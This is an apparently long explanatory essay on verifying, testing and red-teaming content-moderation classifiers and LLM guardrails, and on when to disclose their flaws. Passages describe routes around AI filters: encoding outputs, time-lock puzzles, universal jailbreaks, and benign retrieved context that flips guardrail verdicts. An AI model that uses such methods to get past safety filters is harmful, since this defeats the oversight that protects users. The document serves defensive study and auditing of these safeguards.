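The proof nearly always succeeds for the tiny boxes, but they contain only 10 of the 11,209 medical rewordings. Wider boxes contain more rewordings, but also far more empty space where a counterexample can exist. Each vector has 30 numbers, so a box ten times as wide in every dimension has 10^30 times the volume.

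Casadio and colleagues get better results with the boxes described earlier, drawn around rewordings of a question. For medical questions, boxes drawn around rephrased versions contained 28.7% of the rewordings, about as many as the wider plain boxes, but the same verifier proved 50% of these boxes and only 5% of the plain ones. Training the network on the hardest points in these boxes and switching to the verifier α,β-CROWN raised the proved share to 88%. The machine questions were harder to verify. Boxes drawn around versions with changed words contained 47.7% of the rewordings, but a complete verifier proved only 45% of the boxes, even after similar training.

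A rewording is protected only if it falls inside a box the verifier has proved, but the shares above count all boxes, proved or not. In a later experiment, the proved boxes contained 70.6% of the medical rewordings and 21.7% of the others. The totals match the number of rewordings the team generated to draw the boxes, so these figures probably don't measure protection against new wordings.

The method also assumes that rewording a sentence preserves its meaning. Two annotators checked 290 examples and judged that 70% to 88% of a language model's rephrasings still deserved the original label, depending on the annotator and the dataset. In one example, the model turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" When the team searched the boxes for sentences of the wrong class, it found some in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes. One was "You a chump", which was in a box of questions about whether the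 speaker is a machine. The low count is encouraging, but the search covered only sentences that the team had generated.

People who post hate speech often try to hide what they mean, which nobody asking questions in these datasets is doing. A program's list of likely rewordings would therefore probably miss more of the rewordings in hate speech than in these datasets.

### Certified but wrong

A certificate shows that the classifier's answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and gives one fixed answer a probability of 75% every time. With two possible answers, the formula for randomized smoothing still gives every input a certified radius of 0.67 times the noise level.

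The same thing happens to a lesser degree with useful classifiers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports on a network that sorts small pictures of clothing. Its answers were certified for 83.65% of the test pictures and both certified and correct for 79.54%, so about one certified answer in 20 was wrong. The second figure, called verified robust accuracy, is more informative, but measuring it requires labelled pictures.

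A live system has no such labels. Suppose someone rewrites a hateful post until a smoothed classifier classifies it as benign, with 90% of the noisy copies getting that answer. The platform can compute a certificate for "benign", with the same radius a harmless post would get from the same vote. Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates are often described as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the input is clean and the answer correct. For the rewritten post, the certificate gives a distance within which the classifier will keep wrongly classifying it as benign.

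The guarantee helps if the platform has the original post, because an evader must then change it by more than the certified radius or start from a post the classifier already misses. But a platform that sees only the altered post can't tell how much the evader changed it. Cullen and colleagues argue that such a platform can reliably learn only that some inputs have no certificate, and it could send those to a moderator. Altered inputs may also tend to have smaller radii, but no theory guarantees this.

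Cullen and colleagues accept in principle that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make companies neglect other defences, so that certification becomes "security theatre". They support this prediction mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising. Their argument is a good reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it doesn't show that certified models are less safe in practice.

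### Harms missing from the specification

A proof that a classifier withstands swapped synonyms doesn't show that it will catch a new slur, and a guardrail certified against requests for weapons may let through requests for help with blackmail. Omissions from a specification can also be less obvious, because the choice of distance measure excludes some alterations.

Changing every pixel value in a small colour picture by one step can exceed the certified radius of DualShield, a defence for image hashes, although nobody would notice the difference. Cullen and colleagues suggest combining certificates for several kinds of change, but this takes more computation and still covers only the kinds that someone has thought of.

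The problem remains when the specification is learned from examples. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a language model's internal state while it generates text. The method trains a function b on labelled conversations to be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. If the next state would break a condition that keeps b from falling below zero, the method makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. Under certain assumptions about how the states change, control theory then guarantees that a model that starts in the safe region stays there.

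The "safe region" is wherever the learned function b is positive. If the training data contained no advice on blackmail, b may be positive for such advice, and the model can then give it without leaving the region. The labels are also coarse, since every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening phrase. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only if the learned functions capture the intended safety property.

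### Bugs in the certifier

Even a complete specification is of little use if the program that checks it has flaws. Tobler and colleagues found three such flaws in a certifier published by Leino and colleagues.

That certifier relies on L, an upper bound on how fast the gap between two of the network's outputs can change as the input moves. Suppose the network outputs 5 for "harmful" and 2 for "benign", a gap of 3. If L is 4, moving the input by 0.5 can reduce the gap by at most 2, so "harmful" stays ahead. The certified radius is the gap divided by L, which is 3/4, or 0.75. If the program wrongly calculates L as 0.4, it will certify a radius of 7.5.

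The first flaw caused errors of this kind. The team rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged but made the certifier calculate an L that was far too small. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correct and robust, but the team found counterexamples within the supposedly safe distance for 8,682 images. Someone could use this flaw to publish a model that appears far more robust than it is.

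A second mistake made the program certify an answer at any distance when all the outputs were equal. The third flaw came from rounding. Computers usually store numbers with limited precision, so calculations with very small weights can produce an L of exactly zero. An L of zero would mean the outputs never change, so the program would certify everything.

The method itself also had a weakness. The certifier estimated L with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too small. Certification requires an estimate that is never below the true value.

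Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker confirms that the code meets a formal definition of robustness, given a few standard mathematical facts that the team states without proof. The program uses exact fractions, computes an upper bound on L and tracks any error from shortening numbers. On a digit classifier trained to be robust, it certified 95.74% of the test images, almost as many as the old program's 95.76%.

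Certifying an answer takes about 8 milliseconds once the program has calculated L. Calculating L took 20 minutes for the clothing classifier and hours for a network that classifies small colour photographs. All the networks were fairly small image classifiers without attention layers. Some floating-point problems also remain, probably partly because the proof treats the network's own arithmetic as exact, whereas networks normally run on rounded numbers.

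### Can any filter judge meaning?

David Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that filters cannot meet a requirement to decide whether a language model's output is harmful in meaning, even with better software.

Their first argument is that a filter can't always tell whether code written by a chatbot is harmful. Whether a program is malicious depends on what it does when it runs, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can settle such questions correctly for every possible program.

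The second argument requires a model that can follow an instruction to write its answer in a reversible code, and a user who can decode it. The filter receives only the coded text, whose meaning may be harmless or harmful depending on the code. To be certain of stopping the harmful messages, it would have to block nearly everything. Glukhov and colleagues also note that a person can combine individually harmless answers into something harmful.

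These arguments show that a filter can't be perfect, but it can still be useful. Rice's theorem applies only when a filter must give the right answer for every possible program. A real filter can reject any program or coded text it can't assess, though it will then refuse some legitimate requests. Rejection is less effective against harmful plans assembled from harmless parts, because no single part looks suspicious.

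In 2025, Sarah Ball and colleagues used cryptography to prove a related result, that language models can exist for which no efficient filter can separate certain harmful prompts from benign ones. Their construction uses time-lock puzzles, messages that take a set amount of computation to open. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and act on the message, but a faster filter that uses less computation can't. They also identified a setting in which filtering the model's output is computationally infeasible.

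The result depends on standard but unproved assumptions about what is hard to compute, and on the filter having less computing power than the model. The second condition often holds in practice, because developers want guardrail classifiers to use little compute. But the theorem proves only that such models can exist. It doesn't show that every chatbot is one, or how often real filters fail. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone and has to be part of the model's own judgment.

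This is consistent with the certificates described earlier, which cover alterations defined without reference to meaning, such as editing five words or adding 20 tokens. The theorems concern the much larger set of all inputs with the same harmful use, which platforms would ideally cover.

### Making evasion expensive

A specification can avoid the question of meaning by describing what an evader would have to pay for. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) does this for classifiers that detect spam and similar abuse from measurable features, such as an account's number of followers. The guarantees hold for every possible input, including kinds of account that didn't exist when the classifier was trained.

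Three of their five properties show the idea, with F as the score and a score of 0 or more counting as malicious:

- Monotonicity requires F to move in only one direction as a feature increases. More followers might only ever make an account less suspicious, for example. Someone who wants to use this feature to evade the classifier then has to buy followers, which costs money.
- Stability requires that changing one particular feature moves F by no more than a constant c. If c is 1 and an account scores 1.2, changing that feature alone can't bring the score below 0.2, so the account stays flagged.
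- High confidence requires that if the classifier is, say, at least 98% sure that something is malicious, changing features that are cheap to alter can't reverse the verdict.

To train such a classifier, the program alternates between looking for violations and repairing them until the verifier finds no more. For example, websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency tend to run many background processes, so running more of them should never make a site look less suspicious. The verifier found that an early version of the classifier scored a site with three processes lower than the same site with one. The program added a constraint that ruled out this violation and resumed training.

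A classifier for spam accounts on Twitter satisfied all five properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower than an ordinary model's, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher. That is a modest loss of accuracy for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a list of known examples.

This approach is harder to apply to hate speech. The classifiers it verifies consist of logical rules, which are much simpler to verify than a transformer, and they use features that differ in how hard they are to change. Changing the words of a post takes almost no effort, so a classifier whose score hardly depended on easily changed features would have to ignore most of the text. The approach looks more promising for signals around a post, such as account age or follower count. A platform could use those signals alongside a text classifier, though long-standing accounts can post hate speech too.

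### What a test suite can find

Functional tests address the problem of meaning by having people write or check real sentences and decide the right answer for each. HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, uses 3,728 short English posts to test 29 specific abilities, 18 involving hateful posts and 11 involving harmless posts that resemble them. Some posts contain misspelled slurs or hate expressed through negation, while others quote hate speech to condemn it.

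Perspective recognised about 90% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged about half of the harmless ones, including more than 80% of those that condemned hate speech by quoting or referring to it. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this pattern. A proof can lock in false positives, as it did for the small toxicity classifier described earlier, and tests of harmless sentences about gay people would also expose these errors.

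Passing HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks these particular weaknesses, as Röttger and colleagues stress. The test posts are also public, so a developer could train a model to pass without improving it much otherwise.

Random sampling gives a more general result, an upper limit on the classifier's failure rate. Suppose a tester draws 300 harmful posts at random and the classifier flags all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

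The limit applies only to posts drawn from the same source as the test posts. If the failure rate is 1%, an evader who makes 300 random attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one post through. Most evaders search deliberately for posts that will get through rather than trying posts at random.

### Paying people to break it

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system, comes closer to that situation. Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are among the largest for a guardrail. In the first round, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over about two months trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered a reward of up to $15,000, but nobody found one.

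That prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In February 2025, it opened a public demonstration with eight levels of questions. Over about a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Four people passed all eight levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

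The two rounds tested different systems, so they don't show that the second group was more skilled. But they illustrate why "no success in 3,000 hours" isn't a failure rate, since the hours measure how hard particular people tried, with particular rewards, against a particular version. Unlike a certificate, that evidence doesn't automatically apply to a stronger attacker, and a retrained classifier needs new tests as well as new proofs.

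In 2026, Anthropic presented a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. One of the main changes was that the new classifiers read the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it. The earlier system had judged the output in isolation, which was a weakness.

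### When harmless context changes the verdict

Giving a classifier more context can create problems. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to a user's question before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such documents affect guardrail classifiers. The study ran five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful questions, first with each question alone and then with five Wikipedia passages added.

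The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same. On average, it changed for 10.9% of the questions, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of the questions, with about 90% of those changes for the worse. So for every 100 harmful questions, it missed about 22 that it had caught before and caught about 2 that it had missed.

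The team also had the guardrails judge about 54,000 answers from eight language models. Adding the passages to the question changed 8.4% of these verdicts on average. The answers had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 changes by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five guardrails on questions but the least stable on answers.

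A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect, and even randomly chosen passages changed some verdicts. Having the models reason for longer or telling them to consider the context helped only slightly. Because She and colleagues only compare two verdicts on the same question, a developer can run their test on real traffic without labelling anything.

None of the text certificates described earlier would cover this change. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, so five of them add well over a thousand tokens, while erase-and-check allowed for only 20. Now that testing has revealed the problem, a developer can state the missing requirement, that adding retrieved documents must not change the verdict on the user's question. The developer can guarantee this without a verifier by having the classifier judge the question before the system adds any documents. A separate check would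 then have to deal with harmful material in the documents, and with answers that are harmful only in combination with them.

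## What does a published flaw tell someone trying to evade a classifier?

She et al. published how often five guardrail models changed their verdicts when someone added harmless documents to a question. Developers can use those results to repair a system, but people trying to evade it can read them too. How much a disclosure helps them depends on how much work they still have to do. The table lists six kinds of disclosure, starting with the hardest to use directly.

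| What someone publishes | What an evader would still need | What an auditor gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | To find it | Grounds to reject a claim of complete protection |
| Overall error rates | To learn which items get through | A way to compare systems and check a developer's claims |
| Weak categories | Wording that works, and a message that fits the category | Knowledge of which groups or topics the classifier handles badly |
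| Certificates for single inputs | An alteration that works outside the certified set | A check on whether a particular item is protected |
| Missed examples | A way to adapt them, unless they are useful as they stand | Evidence to inspect, relabel and rerun |
| Model weights | Computing power and some skill | The means to repeat every test, compute certificates and look for causes |

Which published flaws help an evader most can depend on the type of content. A published example of a hateful post that a classifier missed helps only with that post, and someone who wants to say something else has to start again. But if the example is a request for dangerous instructions, it is useful to anyone who wants the same instructions.

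### Error rates and weak categories

An evader learns almost nothing from hearing that a flaw exists, because every classifier in use misses something and evaders already assume so. Error rates are only slightly more useful. Kezins and colleagues trained a BERT classifier with 86% recall. An evader would learn from that figure that the classifier misses about one in seven randomly chosen harmful items, but not which ones.

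Published accuracy figures help auditors more than evaders, provided that someone breaks them down. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The best of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, but this average combines 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks with 33.8% on new ones. The three figures imply that about nine in ten prompts came from public benchmarks. Young suspects that developers had used these benchmarks for training, although the new prompts may also have been harder. A company choosing a guardrail would want to know about this gap, but an evader learns from it only that new attacks work better than old ones, which is unsurprising.

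An evader can learn from a published flaw which kinds of content a classifier is more likely to miss. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues found that classifiers built on BERT made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other protected groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models for the same weakness, using 325 hateful sentences from HateCheck about each of seven groups and changing only the name of the group. All four models scored above 95% on the full test suite, averaged over hateful and harmless posts. But Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for sentences about women than for the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher.

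Someone who wants to abuse women learns from this that their chances of evading the classifier are a little better, though Hy4 still flagged about nine in ten of these sentences. Someone who wants to abuse Muslims learns nothing useful.

Auditors learn much more, because Wang and Song also compared the models' explanations. Hy4's explanations usually classed a missed sentence about women as personal dislike or an attack on an individual, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. Such explanations show that a model applied its stated criteria inconsistently, though they don't prove how it reached its decision.

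The obvious fix was to give the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. This narrowed the gap to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and with it Hy4 missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before.

Five years of publicity therefore haven't eliminated this weakness. The comparison is loose, since these are new models from other developers, and the gap was small or absent in the other two.

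Some published weaknesses are too broad to guide anyone. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), David Hartmann and colleagues found that all the commercial moderation services they audited repeatedly missed implicit hate, which attacks a group without open insults. People who write veiled hate already exploit this weakness, and others would still have to work out what to write. The audit also found that words such as "gay" and "disabled" contributed to false alarms. Publishing false alarms is less risky than publishing misses, because an evader gains nothing from a harmless sentence that is wrongly flagged.

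### Should certificates stay secret?

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an evader who could see an image classifier's certificates usually found smaller successful alterations than existing methods did. The abstract gives the advantage as "74% more often", but the paper doesn't show how the team calculated this number. In the main results, the certificate-based method produced the smallest alteration in 63% to 97% of successful cases, depending on the test. For the hardest test, the text gives 54% instead of the table's 63%.

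The experiment compares different search methods rather than one method with and without certificates, so it doesn't isolate what the certificates contributed. The new method's smaller alterations also didn't make it succeed more often. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it succeeded for 63% of pictures at one noise level and 52% at another, compared with 82% and 91% for the best older method.

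Small alterations matter to an evader who must hide the changes from a person or another program. Someone who posts a threat only needs readers to understand it. They might learn from a certificate that changing two words can't get the threat past the classifier, but they could rewrite the whole sentence. Certificates for a list of known illegal images would be more sensitive, because they would show which images have no proven protection against small alterations.

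Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should treat certificates as highly confidential. They acknowledge that hiding only a smoothed classifier's certificates achieves little, because anyone who knows the noise level and the vote shares can calculate the certificates with the formula given earlier. Even a rough guess at the noise level may be enough, since in some tests the method kept its advantage when the evader overestimated the noise by 50%.

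They therefore want operators to release only the final answer. But a moderation service's customers need scores to set their own thresholds, and without them auditors would find it harder to see how many items the classifier had only just caught.

Keeping certificates secret is also useless against anyone who has the weights, because they can compute the certificates themselves. The evader in these experiments had nearly that much access. The results therefore show that certificates help evaders an operator can hardly hide them from, but don't measure how much secrecy would slow down anyone else. Cullen and colleagues expect that an evader who first had to build an imitation of the model would find evasion much harder, but they leave testing this to future work. This is plausible for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. For a guardrail that anyone can download, such as Llama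 Guard, secrecy would mainly hinder auditors who lack the resources to recompute the certificates.

The team published its method and code anyway. It argues that ignoring a new kind of attack gives only an illusion of security, that researchers have always published attacks, and that earlier ones, such as poisoning the training data, "can now be protected against". The last claim is optimistic. In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues describe a cycle in which new attacks keep defeating new defences.

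Still, publishing the finding is consistent with keeping certificates secret. The finding is a warning to every operator, while the certificate for one input to one deployed model matters mainly to that model's auditors and attackers. The position paper makes a similar distinction by calling for open certification software that outsiders can audit.

### Testing the advice of Kezins and colleagues

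Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that publishing verification results could inform evaders who have the weights, and they advise operators to treat the results as sensitive. But they call direct exploitation "non-trivial" because nobody can turn a counterexample vector back into text.

They are right that the vectors are hard to exploit, but there is a simpler reason. A vector has meaning only inside the model that produced it, so it is useless to someone without the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can score real sentences directly and has little need for the vector.

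The appendix to their paper is more revealing because it includes two exchanges that got past the classifiers, one with sexist generalisations and one with insults about Chinese people. Both are already text, so an evader doesn't need to decode them.

The code reveals more than the two examples do. The base models and both datasets are public, and repeating the experiments takes few resources, so anyone could train similar classifiers and list every harmful item they miss.

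In this case, publication did no obvious harm. The team trained the classifiers for the study and didn't deploy them, and the missed items were already in a public dataset. The examples also helped readers see for themselves that the label of the first one is debatable.

Advice on disclosing flaws in a deployed guardrail would need to distinguish between kinds of results. A bare SAT answer is nearly useless to an evader. A report that the classifier failed on the cluster for one type of hate speech would reveal a weak category. A list of harmful texts that scored below the threshold most needs protection, because the texts might be ready to use. Such a list comes from ordinary testing, though, and would be just as sensitive without any formal verification.

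### Do flaws carry over to other models?

Nobody uses these classifiers, but their misses could still help someone evade a deployed model if that model missed the same text. The team's results suggest that missed text transfers poorly to other models when it is unaltered. At the main thresholds, Llama-3.1-8B caught every harmful test item that BERT or GPT-2 missed. This somewhat overstates Llama's performance, because the team chose its threshold using the same items.

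Wang and Song found 26 posts in HateCheck that all four of their models misjudged. That is 9.5 times the number expected if the models' errors were unrelated within each type of post, which is about 2.7. But 24 of the 26 were insults or threats that the models called hate speech, though HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they didn't target a protected group. At most two were hateful posts that all four models missed.

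Texts that someone has altered to fool one model also fool other models more often. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, altered texts to fool small classifiers built on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They then gave these texts to Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters. For ToxiGen's statements about minorities, between 8% and 15% of the alterations also changed Llama Guard's verdict from correct to wrong.

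The main text calls this negligible, but the figure also counts harmless statements that Llama Guard wrongly flagged after the alteration. For toxic statements, the ones that matter for evasion, the rate was 31% to 42%. For a set of online comments, the overall rate was only 1.8% to 3.1%. Llama Guard's categories don't cover ordinary rudeness, so it had recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before the alteration, which left few detections for the alteration to undo.

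Access to the weights made a much bigger difference. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga used Llama Guard's weights to alter ToxiGen statements, they succeeded on 80.5% of them. Against the small classifiers, they succeeded on 33% to 69% of texts. The paper also reports that accuracy fell to nearly zero, but this figure seems to cover only texts on which the attack had already worked.

The weights also let the researchers look for causes and possible repairs. In the RoBERTa classifier for online comments, switching off one attention head restored 70 percentage points of accuracy on the altered texts. That figure overstates the benefit, because at least three quarters of those texts were harmless comments that the classifier flagged only after the alteration. The head mainly detects toxicity, so switching it off makes the classifier flag fewer comments. On a test set that was 90% toxic, switching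 off this head and one other reduced accuracy by 37 points. The repair could therefore make evasion easier, and an auditor without the weights would have struggled to discover this.

The same head was also the weakest point in the RoBERTa classifier for ToxiGen. The two BERT classifiers also shared a weak head, even though they were trained on different data. Companies that build guardrails on the same public base model may therefore inherit the same weakness.

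*EvoHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, reports more transfer for rewritten texts. For each moderation model, 1,000 rewrites developed against it were tested on other models. Between 48.7% and 55.4% were still readable and got past the second model, about two thirds to three quarters of the success rate against the original one. These percentages appear to include every readable rewrite that the second model missed, while Furniturewala and Zubiaga counted only texts whose originals Llama Guard had judged correctly.

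The kind of alteration probably also explains part of the difference. *EvoHarmBench* looks for strategies that work across many texts, whereas alterations calculated from one model's weights can exploit details that other models don't share. A published description of a general strategy may therefore put operators of other models at greater risk than a list of texts that one classifier missed would.

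## When does publishing a flaw help defenders more than evaders?

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Users can replace a stolen key much faster than they can replace the whole system. Modern cryptographers therefore tend to publish their designs, so that outsiders can look for mistakes, and keep only the keys secret.

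A classifier has no key that its operator can replace after a leak. An evader wants to know the decision boundary, which separates content that scores above the threshold from content that doesn't, and that boundary depends on all the weights together. Retraining changes the boundary, but the classifier learns the new one from much the same examples, so it will probably still miss many of the same texts.

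Kerckhoffs's principle applies to some parts of the system. A valid certificate protects an item even from someone who has the model's weights. The written policy and overall error rates also resemble a cipher's published design, because outsiders can examine them at little risk. A list of harmful texts that the classifier misses is more like a key. The legal scholar Peter Swire makes an exception to openness for private keys, passwords and safe combinations.

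### Who gains more?

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two slogans that contradict each other. Computer security experts hold that there is "no security through obscurity", while a wartime slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". He sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
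|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Error rates broken down by target group fit the open-source case. A ready-to-use request for dangerous instructions fits the military case if a guardrail misses it and nobody knows how to block it. If the operators of several guardrails could all fix the flaw, it fits the information-sharing case, in which they warn each other and keep the details from everyone else.

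According to Swire, secrecy works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can easily try again and learn from each attempt. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) highlights his example of surveillance, where secrecy helps the defender a great deal. Swire calls the amount attackers learn per attempt L. L is high when a comment system warns people before they post, and low when a platform quietly shows a flagged post to fewer readers.

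The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that anyone can run a program as many times as they like. Swire replied, as quoted in Aitel's mailing-list post (2004), that they can't if it runs on somebody else's system. The same distinction applies to a moderation service on a company's servers and a guardrail that anyone can download. Secrecy about flaws gives the company some time, but it helps much less with the downloadable guardrail.

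Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps attackers less if they would have found the flaw themselves, would have heard about it from each other, or lack the skill to use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" where they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. What a researcher publishes therefore affects who benefits. A paper that describes how to calculate alterations from a model's weights helps people who can write the program, while a finished tool also helps people who can't.

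Defenders gain little from publication if they already knew of the flaw. Otherwise their gain depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and whether it reaches every affected system. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another team would soon have published the same finding. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

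They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they are mainly concerned with research that gives attackers a new capability, such as imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone. That attack exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. The operator of a flawed classifier can at least try to repair it, so the comparison with software fits classifiers somewhat better.

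### Counting evader-days

A rough calculation shows how these factors interact. Count one evader-day for each day on which one person can use the flaw. Suppose that 10 people find it on their own and that publication raises the number to 200. The numbers are invented, and the count stops after 180 days:

| What happens | Evaders × days | Evader-days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes or fixes the flaw | 10 × 180 | 1,800 |
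| A researcher publishes it at once, and the operator fixes it in a week | 200 × 7 | 1,400 |
| A researcher reports it privately, and the operator fixes it in 30 days, before publication | 10 × 30 | 300 |
| A researcher publishes it, and nobody can fix it | 200 × 180 | 36,000 |

The ranking depends on whether the operator can repair the flaw. Immediate publication is slightly better than silence if the repair takes a week, equally bad if it takes nine days, and 20 times worse if there is no repair. Private reporting is best because almost nobody but the operator learns of the flaw. The repair could take 140 days before private reporting became as bad as immediate publication.

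But an operator might ignore a private report, so researchers often set a deadline for publication. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the length of this protected period as a choice a public body can make to influence how fast and how well a company repairs its product. Suppose the researcher publishes after 90 days of inaction and the operator then needs a week to repair the flaw. The total is 10 × 90 + 200 × 7 = 2,300 evader-days. That is worse than silence if the flaw would otherwise have lasted 180 days, but better if it would have lasted more than 230. If the deadline prompts the operator to repair the flaw on day 80, the total is 800.

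The table also assumes that a repair works completely. Suppose instead that it stops 80% of evaders. After a private report and a 30-day repair, keeping the details secret leaves 2 of the 10 evaders active for the other 150 days, for a total of 600 evader-days including the repair period. Publishing the details after the repair leaves 40 of 200 evaders active, for a total of 6,300. The repair would have to stop at least 95% of evaders for publication to be no worse than leaving the flaw secret and unrepaired.

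These totals leave out the other benefits of publication, such as letting customers compare products or letting people prove that their posts were wrongly removed. They also count a person who gets an insult past a comment filter the same as one who obtains instructions for a weapon.

### How repairable is a classifier?

Software patches are often easy to write and fully resolve the flaw, as Shevlane and Dafoe note. Most repairs to a classifier are less complete. The quickest is to block the reported text, but an evader can reword it. An operator can also lower the threshold within minutes, but this affects all content and causes more false alarms.

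Retraining on examples of the flaw is more precise but less predictable. Some evidence suggests that it works. Grover's developers filtered the fake news articles their model wrote through a detector, and the articles that got through were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this training to a vaccine and count the result as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Repairs can also create new misses. When researchers gave a language model a definition of hate speech, it began to miss some statements about immigrants.

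A few flaws can be repaired completely, such as the problem described earlier of retrieved documents changing a guardrail's verdict on a question. Flaws in how the system passes content to the classifier are generally the most like software bugs, because a programmer can edit the code without changing what the model has learned.

A repair helps only the systems that receive it. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can update it for all customers at once. The developer of a downloadable guardrail can release a new version, but the old files keep working, and companies that have trained their own variants would have to repeat that training. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems building by building. A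 new perceptual hash has the same drawback because it requires rehashing.

Swire considers disclosure most useful to defenders when a product has many outside users whom nobody can warn privately. Downloadable guardrails fit this description well, since publication may be the only way to reach everyone who runs one, though many of them will never install the repair. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that reports of a flaw often don't reach other companies, which delays repairs when the flaw affects several systems. Whether disclosure helps defenders depends most on how long operators take to repair classifiers, but nobody seems to have published figures on this.

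### When people know the rule

Another approach is to design the classifier on the assumption that everyone will learn its rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between "Jury", who publishes a classifier f, and "Contestant", who sees f and may then change an input x to y. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, and the change costs c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance gains 2, so a change is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants f(y) to match the correct answer for the original input x.

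Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict how well a child will do. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants to admit children from households with more than 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to any family. If the school publishes a threshold of 90, a family with 51 books will buy 39 more, but a family with 50 would gain nothing by buying the 40 it needs. The school admits exactly the families it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule. However, qualified families with fewer than 90 books have to buy books they don't need.

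Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal classifier when costs are separable, which means that c(x, y) is the larger of 0 and c₂(y) − c₁(x) for some functions c₁ and c₂. The cost of extra books has this form. For some other costs, including some that behave like distances, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about search problems, it can also take impractically long to find a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve. Edit distance between texts is a distance-like cost, but these results don't show that it is one of the hard cases.

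The team also tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They set the costs to reflect the income a spammer would lose by changing a message. Removing a malware link, for instance, defeats the purpose of the message. The method was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

The main drawback of disguising hate speech to evade a filter is that readers may no longer understand the message. If people could get any message past the filter without obscuring its meaning, the best published classifier could do no better than give every post the same answer. The theory therefore supports disclosing signals that are hard to fake, such as the age of an account, much more than disclosing which wordings a text classifier misses.

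### What hiding the rule costs

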